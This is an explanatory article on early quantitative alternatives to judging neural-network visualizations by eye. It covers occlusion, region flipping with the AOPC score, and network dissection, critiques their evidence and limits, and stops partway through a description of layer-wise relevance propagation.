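# Early quantitative alternatives to judging neural network visualizations by eye: occlusion, region flipping and network dissection

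## What was judged by eye, and what would a measurement have to add?

Occlusion, region flipping and network dissection are three ways to study image-recognition neural networks by measurement. Researchers introduced them between 2013 and 2017, when most attempts to find out what such networks had learned produced pictures, which were usually judged by whether they looked sensible. Occlusion means covering part of an image and recording how the network's output changes. In region flipping, the experimenter takes a map that ranks the parts of an image by importance, destroys those parts in ranked order and tracks how fast the output falls. Network dissection compares the parts of images where one component of a network is strongly active with the parts that people have marked as a concept such as "lamp" or "grass".

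### Networks, units and scores

A convolutional network passes an image through a chain of layers to produce a list of numbers, one for each category it can tell apart. A typical layer holds a set of filters, small grids of numbers that slide across the layer's input. At each position the network multiplies the filter's numbers by the values underneath and adds up the products, so the result is large wherever the local pattern resembles the filter. The layer then sets negative results to zero (rectification) and often keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood (max pooling). Hadji and Wildes (2018) explain in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* that using the same filter at every position greatly reduces the number of parameters, and that pooling makes the network less sensitive to small shifts while letting later layers draw on larger stretches of the image.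 Training sets the parameters, including the numbers in the filters, by adjusting them until the network's outputs fit the labels on a large collection of images.

In 2012 a convolutional network achieved an error rate of 16.4% on ImageNet, a benchmark for sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, compared with 26.1% for the runner-up. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) began *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* with that result and complained that nobody understood it, so better networks could be built only by trial and error. Their own network, a good example of the type, takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and applies 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels in its first layer. Four more convolutional layers follow, then fully connected layers, where every neuron receives all the values from the layer before. They trained it on 1.3 million photographs.

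A unit is one channel of a convolutional layer (a single filter applied at every position) or one neuron of a fully connected layer. A convolutional unit produces a value at each position, and the grid of these values is its activation map. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes a tool they built to display these maps live from a webcam. For the fifth convolutional layer of their network, it draws 256 maps, one per unit, each with 13 by 13 values. Unit 151 becomes active wherever a face appears, whether human, cat or lion, although "face" is not one of the network's 1,000 categories.

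The last layer gives each category a class score, a number with no fixed range. A final step, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Anyone who measures a network's output has to choose between scores and probabilities. The probability of "dog" can rise because the score for "dog" went up or because the score for "tennis ball" went down. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used scores for this reason.

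### Two kinds of picture

Some visualizations are meant to show what a part of the network, such as a unit, responds to, and others which pixels of a photograph mattered for a single decision. By the time the article *Feature Visualization* (2017) appeared, researchers were calling the first line of work feature visualization and the second attribution. An attribution picture is usually a heatmap, an image-sized map that scores every pixel or region for importance.

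The simplest way to show what a unit responds to is to run a large collection of images through the network and show the ones that activate the unit most. Zeiler and Fergus showed the top nine. A program can also synthesize a preferred image. It starts from a blank or noisy image, computes how the unit's activation would change with each pixel, adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise the activation, and repeats. Simonyan and colleagues did this for whole categories, searching for the image I that maximizes S_c(I) − λ‖I‖², where S_c is the score of category c and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large pixel values.

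Zeiler and Fergus approached this problem with deconvolution, which starts from a real image. They ran the image forward through the network, picked one activation, set all the others in its layer to zero, and worked back down to the pixels. Each step down has three parts. Unpooling puts each value back at the position where max pooling found the maximum, which the network recorded in "switches" during the forward pass. Rectification sets negative values to zero, and filtering applies the layer's own filters, flipped. The result resembles a faint fragment of the original image. For one unit in the fifth layer, the nine image patches that activated it most strongly seemed to have nothing in common until the projections showed the grass in the background of each.

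Gradient heatmaps have a simpler derivation. If the class score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would measure how much that pixel counts. A deep network as a whole is not a weighted sum, but for small changes to a given image it behaves approximately like one, with the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels as the weights. Simonyan and colleagues computed these derivatives in a single backward pass and gave each pixel the largest absolute derivative among its three colour channels. The resulting sensitivity heatmap shows how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly, not how much the pixel contributed to the current score.

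The two families overlap, since deconvolution yields a heatmap when it starts from a class score. Simonyan and colleagues showed that deconvolution computes the same thing as the gradient except at rectification. There, the gradient blocks the backward signal where the forward value was negative, while deconvolution blocks it where the backward signal itself is negative. A later variant, guided backpropagation, applies both rules. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) instead used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP distributes the class score backwards, layer by layer, and preserves the total.

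### Why a convincing picture is weak evidence

Researchers judged these pictures by whether they showed recognizable structure. Zeiler and Fergus saw corners in their projections from the second layer, mesh patterns in the third, dog faces in the fourth and whole keyboards in the fifth. Simonyan and colleagues tried maximizing the class probability instead of the class score and noted that the results were "not visually prominent". Yosinski and colleagues added blurring and other constraints to image synthesis and presented the resulting images as the most interpretable yet for large networks. In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) compared several methods on two photographs and said that guided backpropagation produced the sharpest pictures.

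Visual inspection was sometimes useful. When Zeiler and Fergus examined the first two layers of the 2012 network, they saw filters with little coverage of mid-range frequencies, and artefacts from sampling the image too coarsely. They shrank the filters from 11 pixels to 7 and halved the sampling step, and classification improved. They chose these changes by eye but could test them by measuring accuracy on held-out images. No comparable test was available for most claims about what a unit or a heatmap means.

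*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the difficulty in one figure with three heatmaps of the same handwritten 3. One is random speckle, which anybody would reject. Another highlights the whole digit. It looks clean, and a viewer who expects an explanation of "3" to highlight the 3 might well accept it, but it doesn't show what separates this digit from an 8 or a 9. The last marks the middle horizontal bar and the gap on the left, where an 8 would have a stroke. Samek and colleagues remark that this heatmap reflects human intuition very well.

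People like the last map because they already know that the gap distinguishes a 3 from an 8, but this doesn't show that the network uses the gap. Samek and colleagues point out that a classifier trained without any 3s could not have learned that the gap matters. A map highlighting the gap would look just as persuasive for that classifier, but it would be wrong. It is equally easy to reject an accurate heatmap when a network relies on the background or on statistics spread over the whole image.

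Some of the recognizable structure in synthesized images comes from constraints the researcher adds. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) reports that unconstrained optimization quickly produces images that no person can recognize but that a network classifies with over 99.99% confidence. Blurring and similar constraints made the images easier to recognize but often weakened the network's response, and under the heaviest constraints many categories never reached 99% confidence. Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, calls such constraints a "pre-interpretation" because they push the image towards natural photographs before anyone looks at it.

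Looking only at a unit's top images can also miss some of what it responds to. The nine training images that most strongly activated one unit in Yosinski and colleagues' study were all of dog faces. In another photograph, the unit also responded to flowers printed on a blanket, which nobody would have guessed from those nine images.

A visualization can also get its structure from the photograph and depend very little on the neuron it is supposed to depict. In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) kept the information recorded on the forward pass fixed and changed only the neuron from which the backward projection started. With both deconvolution and gradients, replacing the most active neuron with a random one, or even with a random mixture of all neurons, hardly changed the picture, especially in deep layers. They compared the pictures by eye, on a few images,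 though people can judge whether two pictures differ much more easily than whether one picture is right.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and recomputed the heatmaps at each stage. Guided backpropagation, which had produced the sharpest pictures in the comparison by Grün and colleagues, gave practically the same map throughout. Its output also looked much like that of an edge detector, which involves no trained network. Plain gradients, which look fuzzier and less attractive, did change. Two other methods gave mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, although the pattern of positive and negative values lost all correlation with the original almost at once. Passing this test meets only a minimal requirement,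 that a heatmap depends on what the network learned, but a method's visual appeal did not predict whether it would pass.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) tested whether people could tell from heatmaps what a network relied on. Networks learned to classify photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with words printed on them, and could rely on the photograph, the caption or both. Testing each network on caption-free images showed approximately how much it relied on the caption. Fifty online workers then looked at heatmaps and rated how much the photograph and the caption had mattered. They identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. The study covered only three classes and two heatmap methods. It also cannot show whether the heatmaps were bad or people misread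 good ones, though either problem would mislead someone relying on them.

Researchers continued to judge visualizations by eye after this period. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review of research on explainable AI, found that one in three papers offered only anecdotal evidence and one in five evaluated its method with users.

### What to ask of a number

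Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) developed *Network Dissection* because, they wrote, visualizations reduce a network to "images which themselves must be interpreted". Replacing that interpretation with a number is not necessarily an improvement. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues used their heatmaps to draw boxes around objects and entered a public localization contest. Their error was 46.4% against the winner's 29.9%, a respectable result for a method trained without any boxes. As a test of explanations, though, this score would favor a heatmap that highlights the whole object, such as an entire digit 3, even if the network relied on only part of it. Bach and colleagues declined to score their heatmaps against object outlines for this reason. Four questions help distinguish useful measurements from the rest.

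1. What quantity does it report? The contest score measured how well a heatmap locates an object. It did not measure whether the network used the pixels inside the box.
2. Compared with what? The workers' 52% means something only because guessing gives 50%. A heatmap score needs a random heatmap beside it, and a count of meaningful units needs a count from some arrangement in which meaning should be absent.
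3. Would another user get the same answer? Arithmetic is repeatable, but somebody still picks the size of the grey square or the list of concepts. Agreement is also less than it seems. Bau and colleagues took units whose human-written labels one group of raters had endorsed and showed them to a second group, which accepted between 76% and 91% of the labels, depending on the layer. People can agree about a picture quite well and all be mistaken about the network.
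4. What else could produce the same number? Samek and colleagues used the compressed file size of a heatmap as a secondary sign of quality, since a map without noise compresses well. So does a map with one arbitrary spot on it.

Zeiler and Fergus described occlusion in November 2013 in the same paper as deconvolution, partly as a check on it. Bach and colleagues published pixel flipping in July 2015, and Samek and colleagues extended it from single pixels to regions that September. Network dissection followed in April 2017.

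| Procedure | Date | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 2013 | A trained network, an image, and a grey square that moves across it | A map of the class probability, or of one unit's activity, for each position of the square |
| Region flipping (at first pixel flipping) | Pixels: 2015. Regions: posted 2015, in a journal 2017 | A trained network, images, and a heatmap for each image | A curve of the output as the top-ranked pixels or regions disappear; for regions, also a single number, the average drop |
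| Network dissection | 2017 | A trained network and a collection of images with labelled concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel | The best-matching concept for each unit, with an overlap score, and a count of the different concepts matched in each layer |

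## What did covering part of an image measure?

A network that labels a photograph "boat" may have recognized the boat, or only the water around it. Zeiler and Fergus introduced occlusion to tell these cases apart. If the network relies on the object, covering the object should lower the probability of the correct label, while covering a similar amount of background should not. They treated each image as follows:

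1. Run the intact image through the network and find the unit in the fifth convolutional layer that responds most strongly.
2. Paint a grey square over one part of the image and run the network again.
3. Record the probability of the correct class, the most probable label, and the activity of the chosen unit, summed over its whole activation map.
4. Move the square and repeat until it has covered every part of the image.

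This gives three maps, one for each recorded quantity, with a value for every position of the square. The usual formula for an occlusion map is

occlusion(p) = f(x) − f(x_p)

where x is the image, x_p is the same image with patch p painted over, and f is the output of interest. A large positive value means that the output fell when the patch disappeared. Zeiler and Fergus plotted f(x_p) itself, so important places appear as dips. Since f(x) is the same for every position, the two maps differ only in being upside down.

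An occlusion map records how the network responded when a whole patch of the image was covered, so unlike a sensitivity heatmap, it involves no approximation. It also requires no knowledge of the network's internals, as long as f is the final output. The difficulty is interpreting a drop in f, or the absence of one.

Occlusion values depend on whether they are calculated from scores or probabilities. Suppose a network has only two categories and gives a photograph a score of 5 for "pomeranian" and 3 for "tennis ball". The softmax turns these scores into a probability of 0.88 for "pomeranian". If covering the ball lowers the "tennis ball" score to 0 and leaves the "pomeranian" score at 5, the probability of "pomeranian" rises to 0.99. The occlusion value at the ball is then −0.11, although covering the ball did not change the "pomeranian" score.

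### Three photographs

Zeiler and Fergus published maps for three test images, one of which shows a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. The strongest unit responded to the dog's face, and covering the face reduced both the unit's activity and the probability of "pomeranian". When the square covered the face but not the ball, the network's top label became "tennis ball". For most other positions of the square, the top label remained "pomeranian".

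In the other two images, the strongest unit responded to a different part of the image from the one the classification depended on. In a photograph of a car, the strongest unit responded to text on the bodywork, but the class probability fell furthest when the square covered the wheel. In a scene with several objects, the strongest unit picked out faces, while the classification depended on a dog. Zeiler and Fergus explained the mismatch by the classifier's use of many units at once. Anyone who had looked only at a picture of the most active unit would have named the wrong part of the image as the basis for the decision.

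Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network was locating objects and "not just using broad scene context". They also found that the place where covering the image suppressed a unit's activity matched the place shown in that unit's deconvolution picture. They took this match as validating their other deconvolution pictures.

The three examples support a modest version of the first conclusion. If hiding a dog's face changes the label, the network wasn't relying on the background alone, at least for that photograph. The examples don't show how often this holds, because Zeiler and Fergus gave no count over a larger set of images and did not say how they chose these three.

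The same evidence gives weaker support to the second conclusion. The test covered only the most active unit in the top convolutional layer for each image, whereas the pictures it was supposed to validate came from many units in several layers. Agreement about location is also a weak test of a picture's content. A square large enough to hide a face hides the eyes, nose and fur together, so it can't confirm that the unit responds specifically to the eyes and nose that the deconvolution picture emphasizes. Mahendran and Vedaldi's test with random neurons makes this problem more serious by showing that a deconvolution picture can show the right region and still reveal little about the unit.

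### Do all left eyes count as the same thing?

Zeiler and Fergus put only one occlusion result in a table. It concerns whether training had led a convolutional network to match the left eye of one dog with the left eye of another, even though nothing in the network does this explicitly.

They took five randomly drawn photographs of dogs facing the camera and masked the same part of the face in each. For image i and layer l, they subtracted the layer's values for the masked image from its values for the original:

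ε_i = x_i − x̃_i

Each entry of ε_i is positive if masking lowered that value and negative if masking raised it. If the network treats all left eyes alike, hiding them should push the same entries in the same direction in every image. Zeiler and Fergus therefore kept only the signs and compared them between every pair of images, using the Hamming distance, which counts the entries where two lists differ:

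Δ = Σ H(sign(ε_i), sign(ε_j)), summed over all pairs with i ≠ j

A low Δ means a consistent change. The published values are evidently averages per entry, since a sum of counts could not be as small as 0.067.

| Masked part | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random places | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

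In layer 5, masking an eye changed the network's values more consistently than masking a random part of the dog. Masking the nose did too, but the difference was less clear given the spread in the results. In layer 7, these differences almost disappeared. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that layer 5 establishes "some degree of correspondence" and suggested that layer 7 may be distinguishing between breeds.

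The random masks make this a better experiment than the three photographs because they provide a value of Δ for masks that don't cover a shared part. But their positions may also vary more than those of the eye masks. Layer 5 outputs a 6 by 6 grid of positions with 256 units at each, and its list of values preserves that layout. In five photographs of dogs facing the camera, the left eyes are probably in roughly the same part of the frame, so masking them would disturb the same grid positions every time, even in a network with no representation of eyes. Random masks that fall in different places would disturb different positions and give a higher Δ.

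Zeiler and Fergus do not mention matching the random masks by position across the five images. A stricter control would mask the same coordinates in every photograph, away from the eyes and nose. The drop-off in layer 7 doesn't rule out an effect of position, because that layer is fully connected and has no grid, so such an effect could well fade there too. Five images also give only ten distinct pairs, which are not independent because they share images.

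A larger study shows how much position can explain. Long, Zhang and Darrell (2014), in *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?*, used photographs of 20 kinds of object on which people had marked keypoints such as eyes and noses. For each photograph, they used the network's features to find similar ones, then tried to predict where the keypoints lay. A prediction counted as right if it fell within a tenth of the object's longer side from the marked keypoint. Copying the keypoint positions from the similar photographs got 19.9% right, and aligning the photographs by matching features from the fourth convolutional layer raised this to 24.9%. Position therefore accounted for most of the correct predictions at that tolerance. At a quarter of the tolerance, copying scored 2.35% and matching 4.08%, so the features mattered relatively more for precise placement.

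Long and colleagues also used a simple classifier to identify keypoints from the network's features at those points. Fourth-layer features gave 56% accuracy, compared with 51% for the best version of SIFT, a standard hand-designed image descriptor. Zeiler and Fergus were probably right that convolutional networks represent parts in a comparable way across images, but their five dog images weren't good evidence for it.

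### How much of the image does a unit respond to?

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) used occlusion on a much larger scale, and measured its effect on individual units instead of on the network's decision. They studied two networks with the same architecture, one trained to classify objects in ImageNet photographs and the other trained on 2.4 million photographs to recognize 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bookstores.

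Zhou and colleagues wanted to measure each unit's receptive field, the region of the image that can affect the unit's value at one position. The theoretical size follows from the architecture, because each layer's filters and pooling widen the region by a known amount. To find the size in practice, they selected the images that activated a unit most strongly from a set of 200,000. They covered part of each image with a patch of 11 by 11 random pixels, moved the patch in steps of three pixels, and ran the network on every altered copy, about 5,000 per image. They used random pixels instead of a grey square because, as Grün and colleagues explain, the network may respond to the edges of a plain square.

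For each image, Zhou and colleagues mapped how much the unit's activation changed when the patch covered each position. They then centred each map on the location of the unit's strongest response and averaged the maps. Averaging over images addresses the complaint about isolated examples, at least for the images that activate the unit most.

| Layer | Theoretical width (pixels) | Measured, scene network | Measured, object network |
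|---|---|---|---|
| First pooling | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| Second pooling | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| Third convolutional | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| Fourth convolutional | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| Last pooling | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

In the last pooling layer, a field 72 pixels wide covers only about a seventh of the area the architecture allows. Zhou and colleagues had expected the measured fields to be better localized and to represent more closely what each unit had learned. They used these fields to select image regions for online workers to label.

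However, the small size is not itself a sign of learning, because it occurs with random weights as well as learned ones. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) explained why in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. A pixel near the centre of the field can influence the unit through many paths, because many overlapping filter positions include it, while a pixel at the edge has very few. Influence fades from the centre in a bell curve. In a simplified stack of n convolutional layers, the theoretical width of the field grows in proportion to n, but the width of the region with real influence grows only in proportion to √n.

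Luo and colleagues measured influence with gradients rather than patches, and in other architectures, so their numbers don't transfer directly. In one network with a theoretical receptive field of 505 pixels, the effective field was about 100 pixels wide before training and about 150 after, so it was far below its theoretical size even before training. The natural comparison for Zhou and colleagues' 72 pixels is therefore the same network with random weights, not the theoretical 195. Their table gives a further hint that training isn't the main cause of the small fields, because the object network and the scene network learned from quite different photographs but their fields differ by less than two pixels in every layer.

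### Deleting everything the network can spare

Zhou and colleagues also tested how little of an image the network needs to recognize a scene. They split an image into segments and repeatedly removed the one whose loss least lowered the score for the correct scene, until the network got the scene wrong. The segments left at that point form a roughly minimal image.

In one version, a program drew the segments. In another, Zhou and colleagues used photographs in which people had outlined and named every object, so they could count which objects remained in the minimal images. A bed remained in 87% of the minimal images of bedrooms, a wall in 28% and a window in 21%. A bookcase remained in 96% of those of bookstores, paintings in 81% of those of art galleries, and a carousel in 75% of those of amusement parks. They inferred from these counts that detecting objects is an important part of how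 the network recognizes scenes.

This is far better evidence than a few striking photographs, and the low figure for walls helps rule out the possibility that large segments survived simply because of their size. However, Zhou and colleagues did not report how often a bed survives when segments are removed in random order until the label changes. Also, because their segments followed object outlines, the result could only be stated in terms of objects. A network that relied on the texture of bedspreads, without detecting beds as such, would also have kept "the bed".

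### How large should the patch be?

Unlike a segment, a sliding square has no natural size, and Zeiler and Fergus did not report the size of theirs. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, showed how much the square's size affects the occlusion map. They placed a picture of a tennis ball, first 19 pixels wide and then 84, on a black background of 224 by 224 pixels, and made occlusion maps with squares from 5 to 53 pixels wide.

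For the large ball, squares of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank maps, because even the 29-pixel square hides only about an eighth of the area of the ball's bounding box and the network still recognized the ball from the rest. For the small ball, the highlighted region grew with the square until it was much larger than the ball. This happens because, along one dimension, a square p pixels wide touches an object w pixels wide at w + p − 1 positions. A 19-pixel ball can affect a stretch of 23 positions with a 5-pixel square and 71 positions with a 53-pixel one. In both cases, it would be a mistake to read the highlighted region as the region the network used, and in a real photograph nobody knows beforehand how large the relevant feature is.

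Bansal and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,735 photographs with four networks. Occlusion maps changed more with patch size than two other kinds of heatmap changed with their own settings. Changing the patch size by one pixel, from 53 to 52 or 54, hardly altered the maps. But it made the scores for how well the maps located the main object vary by about 10% of their average for the two ordinary networks.

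The size of the map also depends on the stride, which is the step between positions of the square. For an image d pixels wide, a square p pixels wide and a stride of s, the map has (d − p)/s + 1 values per side, rounded down. With d = 224, p = 29 and s = 3, the map has 66 values per side and requires 4,356 runs of the network for one image. A stride of 1 would require 38,416 runs. A larger stride saves computation but gives a coarser map, which the user has to stretch back to the size of the image. Overlap between squares also makes maps look smoother than the underlying effect. With a 29-pixel square and a stride of 3, neighbouring squares share 26 of their 29 columns, so neighbouring values tend to be similar regardless of the network.

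In practice, people have chosen the patch size by looking at the results. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced a popular heatmap method, includes occlusion maps made with squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide. It favours 35 pixels as "a good trade-off between sharp results and a smooth appearance", which brings back the judgement by eye that occlusion was meant to replace. Publishing maps for several patch sizes would be more informative, because each size tests whether the network needs anything of about that size at that place.

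### When either of two patches is enough

Occlusion's most serious weakness, which changing the patch size does not fix, is that it can miss parts of an image that substitute for each other. Suppose a photograph shows two wheels of a car, and the network needs to see only one of them. The score is 0.9 with either or both wheels visible and 0.1 with neither. Covering only the left wheel lowers the score by 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, and so does covering only the right wheel. Because the score depends entirely on the wheels, the occlusion map is blank, even though covering both wheels would lower the score by 0.8.

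The opposite error occurs if the network needs both wheels. Covering either one then lowers the score by 0.8, and the two drops add up to 1.6, twice the effect of covering both.

| The network needs | Both visible | One visible | Neither visible | Drop from covering one | Drop from covering both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either patch | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both patches | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

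Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, argued that Zeiler and Fergus's method can miss inputs that contribute to the output. Their example is a tiny network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 does not change the output. Gradients also miss the inputs' contribution, because a small change to either input has no effect.

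The 2026 taxonomy *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out more generally that occlusion measures what a patch adds when everything else is present and ignores every other combination. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result, averages over the combinations instead. Two patches can be uncovered in two orders. If either patch is enough, a patch adds 0.8 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, an average of 0.4. Each wheel gets equal, non-zero credit, which seems right. But if the network needs both patches, each adds 0 when it comes first and 0.8 when it comes second, and the average is again 0.4. The Shapley value fixes the blank map but can't distinguish these two cases, which a user might want to do.

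Another option is to start with everything covered and reveal one patch at a time. This test finds both wheels when either is enough, with a rise of 0.8 for each, but finds neither when the network needs both. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes the same two limitations for researchers who disrupt or restore components inside a network one at a time. Running both tests tells the cases apart in this small example.

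How often this happens with real photographs has to be measured, but it can happen in a trained network. In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) constructed such cases by adjusting the pixels of two patches on a background of noise until either patch alone gave the same output as both.

In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs into 49 patches and searched for minimal sufficient regions. Such a region keeps at least 90% of the network's original confidence when everything else is blurred or blacked out, but falls below 90% if it is made any smaller. For 80% of the photographs, ten patches or fewer were enough. With their widest search, about 18% of the photographs had two or more sufficient regions with no patch in common. Allowing the regions to share one patch raised this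 to about 31%. A narrower search found separate regions in only 11%, so these figures depend on how wide the search is and are better read as lower limits.

If a photograph has two separate regions that are each sufficient for the network's label, a small square usually leaves at least one of them intact, and the score may barely move. It could still drop, because Shitole and colleagues tested each region with the rest of the image hidden, and the parts left visible here could pull the network towards another label. Still, a blank or faint occlusion map is poor evidence that a region doesn't matter. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) treats it as established that one image often has several sufficient regions, and collects as many as a search can find.

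Networks also differ in how they combine evidence, which complicates comparisons between them. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) took minimal sufficient regions, deleted patches from them one by one, and counted the reduced regions that kept at least half of the original confidence. The average count was about 330 for VGG19, an older convolutional network, and about 7,268 for Swin-T, a transformer. In VGG19, a few patches together produce a confident answer, and other small groups can replace them. In Swin-T, confidence builds up from many parts and declines gradually as they are removed. Using convolutions doesn't fully explain VGG19's low count, since ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network, averaged about 5,360. Jiang and colleagues traced much of the difference to how a network rescales its values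 between layers. Two networks can therefore produce different occlusion maps even when they use the same parts of an image, because they combine those parts differently.

Redundancy also affects the question Zeiler and Fergus started with. An object usually sits in one place, where a single square can hide most of it. Water, grass or sky often extends across the image, so a square that hides some of it leaves plenty visible. A network that needed both the boat and the water would therefore give an occlusion map with a deep dip at the boat and almost nothing elsewhere, just like a network that ignored the water. Sliding one square across an image can show that the object matters, but it is a poor way to show that the context doesn't. Testing the context would require covering large parts of the background together. With 49 patches there are 2⁴⁹ possible combinations to cover, about 563 trillion,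 so an experimenter removing several patches at once has to choose which ones to remove, and in what order.

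## How did flipping regions turn a heatmap into a score?

One option is to remove parts of the image in the order a heatmap ranks them. If the ranking is right, the network's output should fall quickly. Bach and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits to check the heatmaps from their own method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

### Turning a 3 into an 8

Bach and colleagues' network classified digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small black-and-white images, with 99.2% accuracy. Almost every pixel was either white, with the value −1, or black, with the value 1. They flipped a pixel by multiplying its value by −1, which swapped black and white. Flipping therefore changed almost every pixel as much as possible. They warned that photographs would be harder, because a grey box hides a flower but not a grey road or a koala's fur.

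The researchers computed heatmaps for the 1,011 threes and 983 fours in the test set, flipped pixels in order of their scores, and averaged the network's output for the correct digit. The output dropped sharply when they started with the highest-scoring pixels, but very slowly when they started with the pixels scoring closest to zero. An average over all ten digits showed the same contrast, and in that average, flipping the highest-scoring pixels eventually made the network prefer another digit.

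In another run, they flipped only high-scoring pixels that were not part of the digit. The output for the correct digit again fell quickly, and the flips turned 3s into 8s. LRP had given high scores to the blank area on the left of the 3, and filling that area with ink closes its loops to form an 8.

They also computed a heatmap for "8" on images of 3s and flipped the pixels that counted most strongly against "8". Once they had flipped enough pixels, the network identified the 3s as 8s. Turning 4s into 9s was less successful. The flips produced a noisy blob on top of a stick, and the output for "9" rose only moderately.

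These results explain why Bach and colleagues refused to grade heatmaps against object outlines. Under that method, every highlighted blank pixel would have counted as a mistake, even though flipping those pixels changed the network's output. The researchers expected the same problem in photographs, where bottles can be evidence for a dining table and sky for an aeroplane.

The contrast between high-scoring and near-zero pixels is a fairly easy test to pass. Digits sit near the middle of an MNIST image and the corners are nearly always blank, so a crude map that marked the middle of every image would probably pass. The 3 that becomes an 8 is stronger evidence, because the heatmap marked a specific gap and filling it had the expected effect. Bach and colleagues called the analysis "semi-quantitative" and admitted that digits gave their method a "mild bias". Networks learn digits well, and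 people and networks are more likely to rely on the same features in digits than in complicated photographs. The experiment also tested only one kind of heatmap, so it couldn't show whether LRP was better than other methods.

### From a falling curve to one number

A brown pixel in a colour photograph has no obvious opposite, and changing one pixel among 50,000 rarely matters. Samek and colleagues therefore replaced pixels with regions, and flipping with any operation that destroys the information in a region. A heatmap supplies an ordered list of regions r₁, r₂, …, r_L, with the most important first. The experimenter destroys r₁, then r₂ in the already damaged image, and so on:

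x⁽⁰⁾ = x, and x⁽ᵏ⁾ = g(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, r_k) for k = 1, …, L

Plotting the network's output after each step gives a falling curve. Samek and colleagues summarized it as the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × ⟨ Σ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)] ⟩, summed over k = 0, 1, …, L

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the original image, and x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k regions have gone.
- r_k is the region with rank k in the heatmap.
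- g is the operation that destroys a region, such as filling it with noise.
- f is the network's output for the class that the heatmap explains.
- L is the number of regions destroyed.
- ⟨ ⟩ stands for the average over all images in the test.

Suppose the output for an image starts at 0.9, and two heatmaps rank the same three regions differently.

| | Start | After 1 region | After 2 | After 3 | AOPC |
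|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, order A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| Drop, order A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.7 / 4 = 0.425 |
| Output, order B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | |
| Drop, order B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 / 4 = 0.275 |

Both orders end at 0.2 because they destroy the same regions. Order A gets a higher AOPC because the output falls sooner. Each drop counts at its own step and at every later one, so the drop from the first region counts L times, the drop from the second L − 1 times, and so on. For order A this gives (3 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1) / 4, which is again 0.425.

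An AOPC of 0.425 is meaningful mainly in how far it exceeds the AOPC from flipping regions in a random order, because destroying any large part of a photograph usually lowers the output.

### The comparison

Samek and colleagues compared LRP with deconvolution and sensitivity heatmaps on two networks that other researchers had trained and released. Both had the architecture of the 2012 ImageNet winner. One was trained to recognize ImageNet's object categories, and the other was trained to recognize the scene categories of the MIT Places collection. The test used 5,040 photographs each from ImageNet, MIT Places and SUN397, another collection of scenes. They ran the SUN397 photographs through the MIT Places network, using only categories that network was trained to recognize.

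For each photograph, they computed the heatmap for the label the network itself had predicted, so the test needed no correct labels. They divided the image into regions of 9 by 9 pixels, filled the top-ranked region with random values drawn uniformly from the whole range, and continued down the ranking until they had replaced 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image. They repeated this ten times to average out the effect of the noise, and ran the same procedure with the regions in random order as a baseline. This takes about five million runs of the network for each kind of heatmap on each data set. They chose noise because they wanted a region to count as relevant only if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowered the output, though noise also adds patterns that were not in the photograph.

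### How LRP shares out a score

LRP starts with the output for one class and passes it back through the network, giving each neuron a share called its relevance. In the basic rule, a neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed to the neuron's value:

R_i = Σ (z_ij / Σ z_i′j) × R_j

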